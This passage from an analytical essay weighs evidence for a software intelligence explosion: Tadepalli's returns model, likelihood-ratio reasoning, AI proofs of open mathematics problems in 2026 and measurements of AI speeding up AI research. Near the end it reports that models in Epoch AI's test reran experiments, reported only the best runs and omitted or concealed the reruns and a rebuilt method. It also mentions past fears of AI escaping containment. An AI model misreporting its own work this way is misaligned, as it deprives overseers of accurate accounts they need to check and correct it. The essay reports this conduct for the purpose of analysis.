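Jones's equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He replaces the single pool of labour with many research tasks, some of which AI can do and others that only people can do. AI can then improve in capability, by becoming able to do more of the tasks, and in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of computing on tasks it can already do.

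In his model, a software intelligence explosion needs enough improvement in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks people still have to do limit the pace of research. If those are a tenth of the tasks, and more of one task can't make up for less of another, Thorstad's tenfold limit applies. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks, so it can't replace many human researchers if its chips can run only a few AI ones.

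The returns for each condition must be above one. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, which average about 2.5-fold a year, and measured research effort by staff at the leading companies, which grew about 2.4-fold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these figures give efficiency returns of 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

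Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that the length of task the best AI systems complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling removes about 60 percent of the work that only humans can do. That estimate comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, the central value of the capability returns falls from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above one.

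To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% of draws | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37 percent of draws, capability was sufficient but efficiency was not. The reverse was true in 7 percent, and neither was sufficient in another 7 percent. AI therefore seems more likely to fall short on efficiency than on capability.

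### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli's 0.49 is the share of draws in which two inequalities hold, and it depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right. He says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion, so it can't be used directly as p(B|A) in Nielsen's chain.

The choice of ranges has a large effect. Half the weight in his efficiency estimate comes from the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. On its own, that source would give returns of 1.36. One of the other three sources counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and on its own would give returns of 0.10. It comes from a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Someone who doubts that these scale-dependent gains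 would continue with a fixed stock of chips has reason to give that source more than its one-sixth weight, and would then get a figure well below 49 percent.

The estimate of efficiency returns also depends on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli counts only staff. If he also counted the computing used in experiments, research effort would have grown at 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the central estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

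Tadepalli also names some important omissions from his model. It includes only the computing that companies use to run AI researchers, so it leaves out Whitfill and Wu's possible bottleneck, a shortage of computing for experiments. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that this shortage would prevent an explosion, but otherwise accepts the model, would lower the 49 percent to about 25 percent. Other omissions could make the figure too low. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens if AI takes over research completely. It also doesn't include AI systems that are far better than people at choosing what to work on, except as a gain in efficiency.

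Even a perfect estimate would give the probability of a different event from the middle version of B, because Tadepalli's explosion is defined by long-run behaviour, with no deadline or minimum speed. Suppose the lower of the two returns is 1.07. In the model's long-run phase, efficiency would have to rise more than 10¹⁵-fold before the growth rate became ten times as high, and some limit would almost certainly stop the process first. This draw still counts as an explosion, but a seven-month burst with returns of 0.83 does not. The 49 percent is a reason to distrust a value of p(B|A) near zero or one, but not a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.2.

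The simulation is more useful for showing which measurement would help most. When Tadepalli sorted the draws into fifths by the speed of efficiency progress, an explosion occurred in 0 percent of the slowest fifth and 85 percent of the fastest. Learning that speed exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning the other five inputs together.

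The best existing figure comes from the prices of a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025. Raw prices would be misleading. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but those falls partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing, and small models that are cheap to run only because someone spent more on training. A leading developer could produce a much better figure by measuring how much computing its newest systems need each year to reach a fixed score on the same hardware. If research effort grew at Tadepalli's rate and the systems became four times as efficient each year, the efficiency returns would be 1.6. If they became only one and a half times as efficient, the returns would be 0.47, and in his model no improvement in capability could make up for that.

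## Naming in advance what would count as evidence

Suppose a developer makes that measurement and finds that its systems become four times as efficient each year. A forecaster still has to decide how far to move p(B|A). Probability theory has a rule for this with two inputs, which people find much easier to choose honestly before they see the result.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Then

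posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the ones a person should hold after the observation.

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a probability of 20 percent. They think a certain observation has a probability of 0.8 if an explosion is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If they make the observation, their odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, and their credence rises to 33 percent.

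Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible worlds, an explosion is coming in 20. The observation occurs in 16 of those 20 and in 32 of the other 80, so an explosion is coming in 16 of the 48 worlds with the observation, or one-third. It is coming in only 4 of the 52 worlds without the observation, so a person who looks for the sign and doesn't find it should lower their credence to about 8 percent. If finding a sign would raise a person's credence, looking for it and not finding it must lower that credence.

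An observation that both sides expected equally doesn't change the estimate. If AI companies are 98 percent likely to release better models next year whether or not an explosion is coming, the ratio is 1 and the releases are no evidence either way. Surprise doesn't matter by itself either. An event with a probability of 0.02 on one view and 0.01 on the other raises the 20 percent to 33 percent, as before, but an event with a probability of 0.01 on both views leaves it at 20 percent.

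The probabilities assigned to a second observation need to take the first one as known. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* covered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians had yet to check. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* covered the same proof and its successful check. A reader who doubled their odds after each article would go from 20 percent to 50 percent because of one theorem. The second article should only remove the reader's remaining doubt about whether the proof was right.

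### Signs that people named

In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far* in 2008, a reader asked how anyone could discuss greater-than-human intelligence without defining it. Aaronson replied that people could still recognise some clear correlates of it, such as "being able to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in 1 second or less". Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly ½. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

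Another reader, William Newman, thought that requiring machines to be a billion times better than people set the bar much higher than necessary. He wrote that "singularity" could be a fair description if machines were only ten or a hundred times better and faster than people at designing and manufacturing more effective AIs. Newman's criterion is close to B itself, whereas Aaronson had named a sign of A, human-level machines.

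In 2023 the physicist Mark Srednicki proposed a different test in the comments under Aaronson's retraction. He wanted an AI to find an "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which states that about *n*/ln *n* of the numbers up to *n* are prime, given only the elementary facts the proof needs. Mathematicians first proved the theorem in 1896 with complex analysis, and took another half-century to find a proof without it. Srednicki would also accept an AI that invented complex analysis and the zeta function for itself. He remarked that ChatGPT hadn't yet learned to multiply, and he saw no sign that even human-level AI was close.

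### What AI has proved since

In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. That summer an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten more open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, based on an existing model's prices.

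In September, OpenAI's model produced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. The model proved that they can if a smooth outside force also acts on the fluid, but the case without a force stayed open. Aaronson puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The model verified the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but Aaronson thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood all 166 pages. His list of recent results also includes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which anyone can check by calculation. He corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that its human authors had used AI only for proofreading and other incidental jobs.

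On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, they covered 372 families of problems out of about 4,000 problems that the model had tried, a success rate of roughly 9 percent. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, and each solution took an average of three hours of computing. The success rate matters because a company that announced only its successes could make a weak system look strong by trying enough problems. One manuscript proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis by showing that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip of fixed width. Earlier results had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows farther from the real axis.

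Only some of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse*, complained that some of the proofs were wrong and asked whether anyone could trust the Lean checks on the rest.

Anthropic reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year, but had found a lesser result along the way. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with an internal version of Claude. He had steered the work towards a promising setting, after which, he said, Claude "far outpaced" him.

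The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. A computer-checked proof can mislead people if it proves a slightly different statement, so volunteers used two independent programs to compare Alpöge's theorem with the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several proof checkers by different programmers then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. These checks give a good answer to Woit's question, at least for this theorem.

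People will take longer to understand the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said nobody fully understood it yet, IBTimes Australia reports. Others have shortened the code to 300,000 lines and, by compressing it as much as they could, to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes of dozens of open problems that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved within a few months. Single triumphs could still be a biased sample, so a count over a fixed list is better evidence. The October release included results on 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, by a ranking that Mowshowitz cites. Even such lists need care. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős on which 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August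 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier and the site had only just caught up.

Taken literally, neither of the old tests has been passed. Alpöge's timeline runs 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, or about 3.5 million times Aaronson's one second. Srednicki's test is hard to give to a current system because the system's training text contains the elementary proof. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a workshop where participants worked on the prime number theorem in Lean, but they were following an outline of a known proof, and Srednicki wanted a machine to discover one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives far finer information about the primes than the prime number theorem does, but it draws on a great deal of existing number theory. It is still an open question whether an AI could build such tools from scratch.

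### "Already started"

Two months before that proof, Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on when it would be time to panic. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. In their view, people would first see AI agents escape from containment and conspire to hack websites, and they would see AIs solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

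By September 2026 these things had happened. As a test, Aaronson asked whether he would have agreed in 2006, if shown the past few weeks' news, that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He answered yes and concluded that the singularity "has already started", though very unevenly, with chores such as unloading the dishwasher still left to him.

The test usefully holds people to a standard they set before they knew the outcome. But the sceptics of 2006 had said that warning signs would come before any explosion. That makes the signs probable if an explosion is coming, say 0.95, but doesn't establish how probable they are if no explosion is coming. The likelihood ratio depends on both probabilities. The signs raise a credence of 20 percent to 44 percent if the second probability is 0.30, but leave it at 20 percent if the second is also 0.95. Most sceptics in 2006 would surely have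 chosen a low second probability, because they couldn't imagine a machine that solved such problems without being superhuman in general.

Aaronson's conclusion is also about a broader event than B. He is sure that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI, but enormously uncertain about what they will look like. Someone could agree with both points and still assign only a 20 percent probability to the middle version of B, ten years of progress in twelve months.

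### From solving problems to improving the solver

These results bear strongly on A. Suppose a sceptic in 2023 gave human-level machines by 2110 a probability of 30 percent, and thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 was ten times as likely if such machines were coming as if they weren't. Such a proof should raise the sceptic's probability to 81 percent. Someone who has already raised their probability to 90 percent or more because of what AI could do in 2026 has counted this evidence and shouldn't count it again.

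For p(B|A), the comparison is instead between two futures that both contain human-level machines, only one of which has machines that go on to improve themselves rapidly. Machines that match people at everything will prove hard theorems in either future, so only the timing and manner of the proofs can distinguish the two. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, called the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the October one, as Hindustan Times reports, but a result that shocks everyone may still be about equally likely in both futures, which would put the ratio near 1. If the early proof had a probability of 3 percent with B coming and 2 percent without, it raises a 20 percent estimate of p(B|A) to 27 percent.

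There is an argument for a higher ratio. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. This is the most direct link anyone has offered between the mathematics and B, and it does fit part of AI research, since a program can measure whether new training code runs faster. But mathematics has an unusually quick and reliable test. Sutherland records that one of the independent checkers checked the entire Riemann proof in 28 minutes, while a new training method may need a run of several months before anyone knows whether it works at full size.

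One of the October results shows how large the gap can be. AI systems spend most of their computing on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. The best method people had found takes about *n*^2.37 steps, and OpenAI's model found one that takes roughly *n*^2.25. Yet Mowshowitz notes that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Code that used it to speed up training on the same chips would be much better evidence for B than a far more famous theorem.

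### Signs that would separate the two futures

Both sides expect rapid progress as long as chips, staff and software all grow together. The informative observations are those where one of these stops growing or the feedback loop itself changes. The table starts from a 20 percent credence in the middle version of B and covers four things people might see by the end of 2029. The probabilities are invented, and readers can replace them.

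| Observation | Probability if B is coming | Probability if not | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time halves, and each generation gains as much as before | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38% | 14% |
| With chips and human staff fixed for a year, efficiency rises faster and faster | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 14% |
| Growth in computing slows, and AI progress slows just as much | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% | 29% |
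| AI's gains stay confined to tasks that a program can check | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% | 27% |

The second row has the highest ratio because it comes closest to a small-scale software intelligence explosion. A developer could run this test deliberately by setting aside a fixed group of people and chips, though it would have to keep the group from using improvements made elsewhere in the company.

The test in the third row requires a slowdown in computing growth that the pace of AI progress didn't cause. If investors cut spending because the latest models were disappointing, slow progress and slow computing growth would occur together however strong the feedback was. A slowdown caused by a factory fire or an export ban would be a better test.

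The evidence on the fourth row is mixed so far. Defector argues that AI's gains are largest in purely deductive fields and smaller where experiments decide. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure at a problem physicists have been unable to solve for decades is very weak evidence. The physicist Matt Strassler makes a stronger argument in *So Much News, So Little Time* (October 2026), which is that an AI could invent seven theories of quantum gravity and still need experiments to learn which one describes our universe.

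Strassler also discounts the Navier–Stokes result partly because it is a counterexample, which he considers much easier than proving that none exists. If AI could only find counterexamples, its success in mathematics would be weak evidence about research in general. But the November result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The observations in these rows are not independent, so simply multiplying their ratios can overstate the evidence. If the first two observations both happened, multiplication would give a combined ratio of 10 and a credence of 71 percent. But shorter generations are one reason efficiency might speed up. Given the first observation, the second might have a probability of 0.6 if B is coming and 0.3 if not, which would make the combined ratio 5 and the credence 56 percent.

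### Moving the goalposts and counting every success

In 2008, a commenter on *The Singularity Is Far* predicted that when machines could learn as people do, the response would be "That's not really intelligence". Aaronson now complains of a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can solve famous problems, nobody ever doubted it, and they will reconsider when it does the next thing. These people are raising the probability of the observation under their own view after seeing it, until the ratio in the rule is 1.

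Forecasts made beforehand show whether sceptics can say they saw the Riemann proof coming. A week before the proof, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035, according to Mowshowitz, and in July it had been in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. Few sceptics can therefore say that they expected it. Matt Schwartz can, because he bet in December 2024 that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who expected the proof this year shouldn't change their mind much now that it is here.

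A person may still have good reason to revise a test. Suppose somebody thinks that only a generally superhuman machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and then a system proves it with a mathematician's guidance and a perfect checker. They can fairly conclude that the proof is weaker evidence for B than they had thought. But they should also admit that they were wrong about AI's abilities, and name a result that would change their mind about B.

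Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat each new theorem as a separate confirmation. Suppose someone gives every family of problems in OpenAI's October release a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of B. Multiplying 372 of these gives a combined ratio above 10¹⁵, enough to make almost anyone nearly certain of B. But the solutions came from one model in one project, so they are mostly repeated evidence that the model is very good at mathematics. A forecaster who had known about the 4,000 attempts beforehand could have written down how many successes to expect if B was coming and how many if it wasn't. If both answers were in the hundreds, 372 successes would barely change the odds.

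## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Theorems are indirect evidence about B, because a machine could be superb at mathematics and still be slow to improve itself. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are more direct. Some come from AI companies, which have the best data but publish only what they choose. Others come from outsiders who set a task and check the result. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but leading AI systems failed when outsiders gave them a whole research project to carry out alone.

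### Inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal records. METR published its conclusions in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of what the staff saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

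METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public support for this is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, made without the newest models, was 1.7. Outsiders can't see all of the acceleration for themselves because, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the models behind it finished training between July and October and remain unreleased.

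AI research may have accelerated for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR credited AI with around 80 percent of the current acceleration but stressed the uncertainty of that share. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

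The baseline may also be too low. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow, which would make any normal year look like an acceleration. If the company's normal pace was 1.3 times its pace in those years, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5. The index also mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The size of an acceleration can depend on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings.

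METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would give competitors a road map. That is a serious reason, but outsiders still cannot check how METR arrived at 80 percent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

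The finding is more believable because METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it access and free use of their models, and because the result went against expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

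Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside the report and thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows either basis, but a forecaster should treat the announcement as the opinion of well-informed people rather than as a second measurement alongside METR's.

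### Asking the staff

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls on the company's chat system, people using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. METR called these answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

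METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May, when it reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. It also warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would accelerate greatly well before AI could do all of it. That objection looked good by November, since Anthropic's pace had doubled while people were still in charge of most of the work.

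Speed and value are easy to confuse in such polls, and METR asked about them separately in its own survey. If an engineer uses AI to make a chart in five minutes that would once have taken an hour, the work is twelve times as fast. But the chart might not have been worth an hour of the engineer's time, in which case the increase in value is smaller than the increase in speed.

In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, the median researcher would trade 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If that is the most they would give up, and the alternative is to have no agents at all, they must expect the remaining 60 percent of the team with agents to get as much done as the full team without them. That makes each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). Someone who became 12 times as productive should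 be willing to give up 92 percent of the team. The question was hypothetical and the two companies differ, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 is a good reason not to use the 12 in a model.

### More code and more research

Anthropic also measures code output. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. It had previously reported eight times as much code per contributor in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024.

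Researchers who produce more code don't necessarily produce proportionally more research. Suppose a researcher spends half the time on every project coding and the other half choosing questions, running experiments and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding instantaneous but can't help with the rest, a two-week project takes one week, so the researcher's output only doubles.

The researcher in this example also produces only twice as much code, because there are only twice as many projects to write it for. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, sensible researchers would not have written eight times as much code. So either extra code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code is nearly useless.

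Kwa's simplest model makes a researcher's output equal to

(code)^½ × (other work)^½

Having eight times the code and no more of anything else multiplies output by √8, or 2.83. He calls this the researcher uplift, meaning that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast. He then varied the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily code can replace other work.

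| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so they must be coding extremely fast to write eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, so a modest speed-up is enough.

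As Kwa points out, this stability is a coincidence. It holds because 8 is close to *e*², or about 7.4. Putting the newer 45-fold figure into the same formulas gives an uplift of 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5, and 12.2 with an elasticity of 2. So even setting aside what the code was for, the 45-fold figure is less informative than the 8-fold one, because the result depends much more on the assumed elasticity.

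That question could undermine the eightfold estimate too. AI tends to write longer code. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa calculates that correcting for the middle of that range would lower the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long experiment. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the true increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which by the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. A commenter under Kwa's post described testing product ideas much faster than before, but finding good ones about as often. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with code. That seems fair, though it depends on researchers spending their time where it does the most good, and some may just enjoy coding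 with AI.

Faster researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With computing held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace only 1.77 times, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. METR's estimate that AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace 1.8 times implies an uplift of 2.9 under the same formula. The staff's figure of 12 would imply a 3.9-fold increase in pace, which is above METR's whole range. Kwa's estimate for the spring and METR's for the autumn are therefore roughly compatible, although the exponents are guesses and both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

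Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share Claude's blind spots. The work Claude led may also account for much less than a quarter of the research's value. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

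### Developers who felt faster

METR's 2025 trial is a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. This meant that developers' choices about which tasks to use AI for couldn't explain the difference in time taken. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took them about 20 percent longer when they could use it.

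That slowdown is not a good estimate for 2026, because the developers were using models from early 2025, and Kwa thinks part of the effect came from inexperience with them. The study still gives reason to doubt self-reports, since skilled developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

Kwa writes that when METR looked into repeating the trial with newer models, developers wanted to use AI so much that a randomised trial was no longer feasible. AI probably helps developers who refuse to work without it a lot, so a trial of the remaining volunteers would underestimate its effect. METR instead asked engineers and researchers to estimate the speed-up, and their average answer was around a factor of 2. That is probably closer to the truth for 2026 than a 20 percent slowdown, but the earlier trial had discredited this kind of self-reported estimate.

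### What OpenAI hands over

OpenAI has published data on how often its agents complete research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

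Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warned that some of the gain may reflect changes in those choices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This effect could be large. If agents always succeeded at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, raising the easy share of delegated tasks from 26 to 72 percent would double the success rate from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation are unlikely to explain the whole rise, but only testing agents on a fixed set of tasks could show how much they explain.

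OpenAI also asked its researchers where the important ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the researchers on that stage said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This evidence is thin because it relies on the memories of a few people, but it concerns the source of ideas, which counts of code don't measure.

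### Whole research projects

Epoch AI tested that part directly by giving two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asking each to invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

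On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. The method also seemed copied from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and reporting the best. Training runs vary by chance, so the best of many runs will show a gain even if the method does nothing. If the results are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Both models had identified this problem in their working notes. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns and Fable 5's barely mentioned them, so a person would have had to check everything.

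Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training but still didn't match its performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. These models therefore had trouble implementing the method, so inventing it wasn't the only obstacle.

The test is limited because its only target was one successful invention, and nobody writes benchmarks around the many human ideas that failed. A competent researcher with the same budget might well fall short too.

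Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research questions that had no score to optimize. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

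The agent failed even though reviewers found some of its proposed directions impressive, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study. It abandoned those directions after trying them on small or artificial datasets, dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and spent less than half its budget. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts dozens of times and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

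The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agent had to answer in six days, and two papers is a very small sample. Still, the scores were too low for a little bias to explain.

Agents do much better when a program can score the work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment of this kind in which the agents beat the human baseline. But none of the agents in Prime Intellect's later runs found a fundamentally new method, and their best results used techniques much like those already in the literature.

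These tests used models that were already out of date by the autumn. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer ones on actual tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of the six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, met the standard it sets for an employee. The study doesn't test AI research specifically, and it doesn't cover models the companies keep to themselves.

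### How both can be true

The company data and the tests agree more than their headline results suggest. Both show that AI does engineering very well and that people still supply most of the judgement. A company can still speed up when AI automates only half of a researcher's work. If AI did all of Anthropic's coding instantly and could do nothing else, research output would double, but the same AI would fail every test that required it to run a project alone.

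The evidence does conflict on whether AI can lead research. A system that can't judge when a research question is settled seems unlikely to be able to lead a quarter of a top company's research. Unreleased models may be much better than the ones outsiders tested, or "leading" may often mean carrying out a well-specified task that a person chose and will check. Anthropic could help settle this by giving its internal models a test like that of Kirgis and colleagues, with outside graders. Until it does, the tests deserve more weight on what AI can do alone, and METR's assessment on how fast the company is moving.

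### Time horizons

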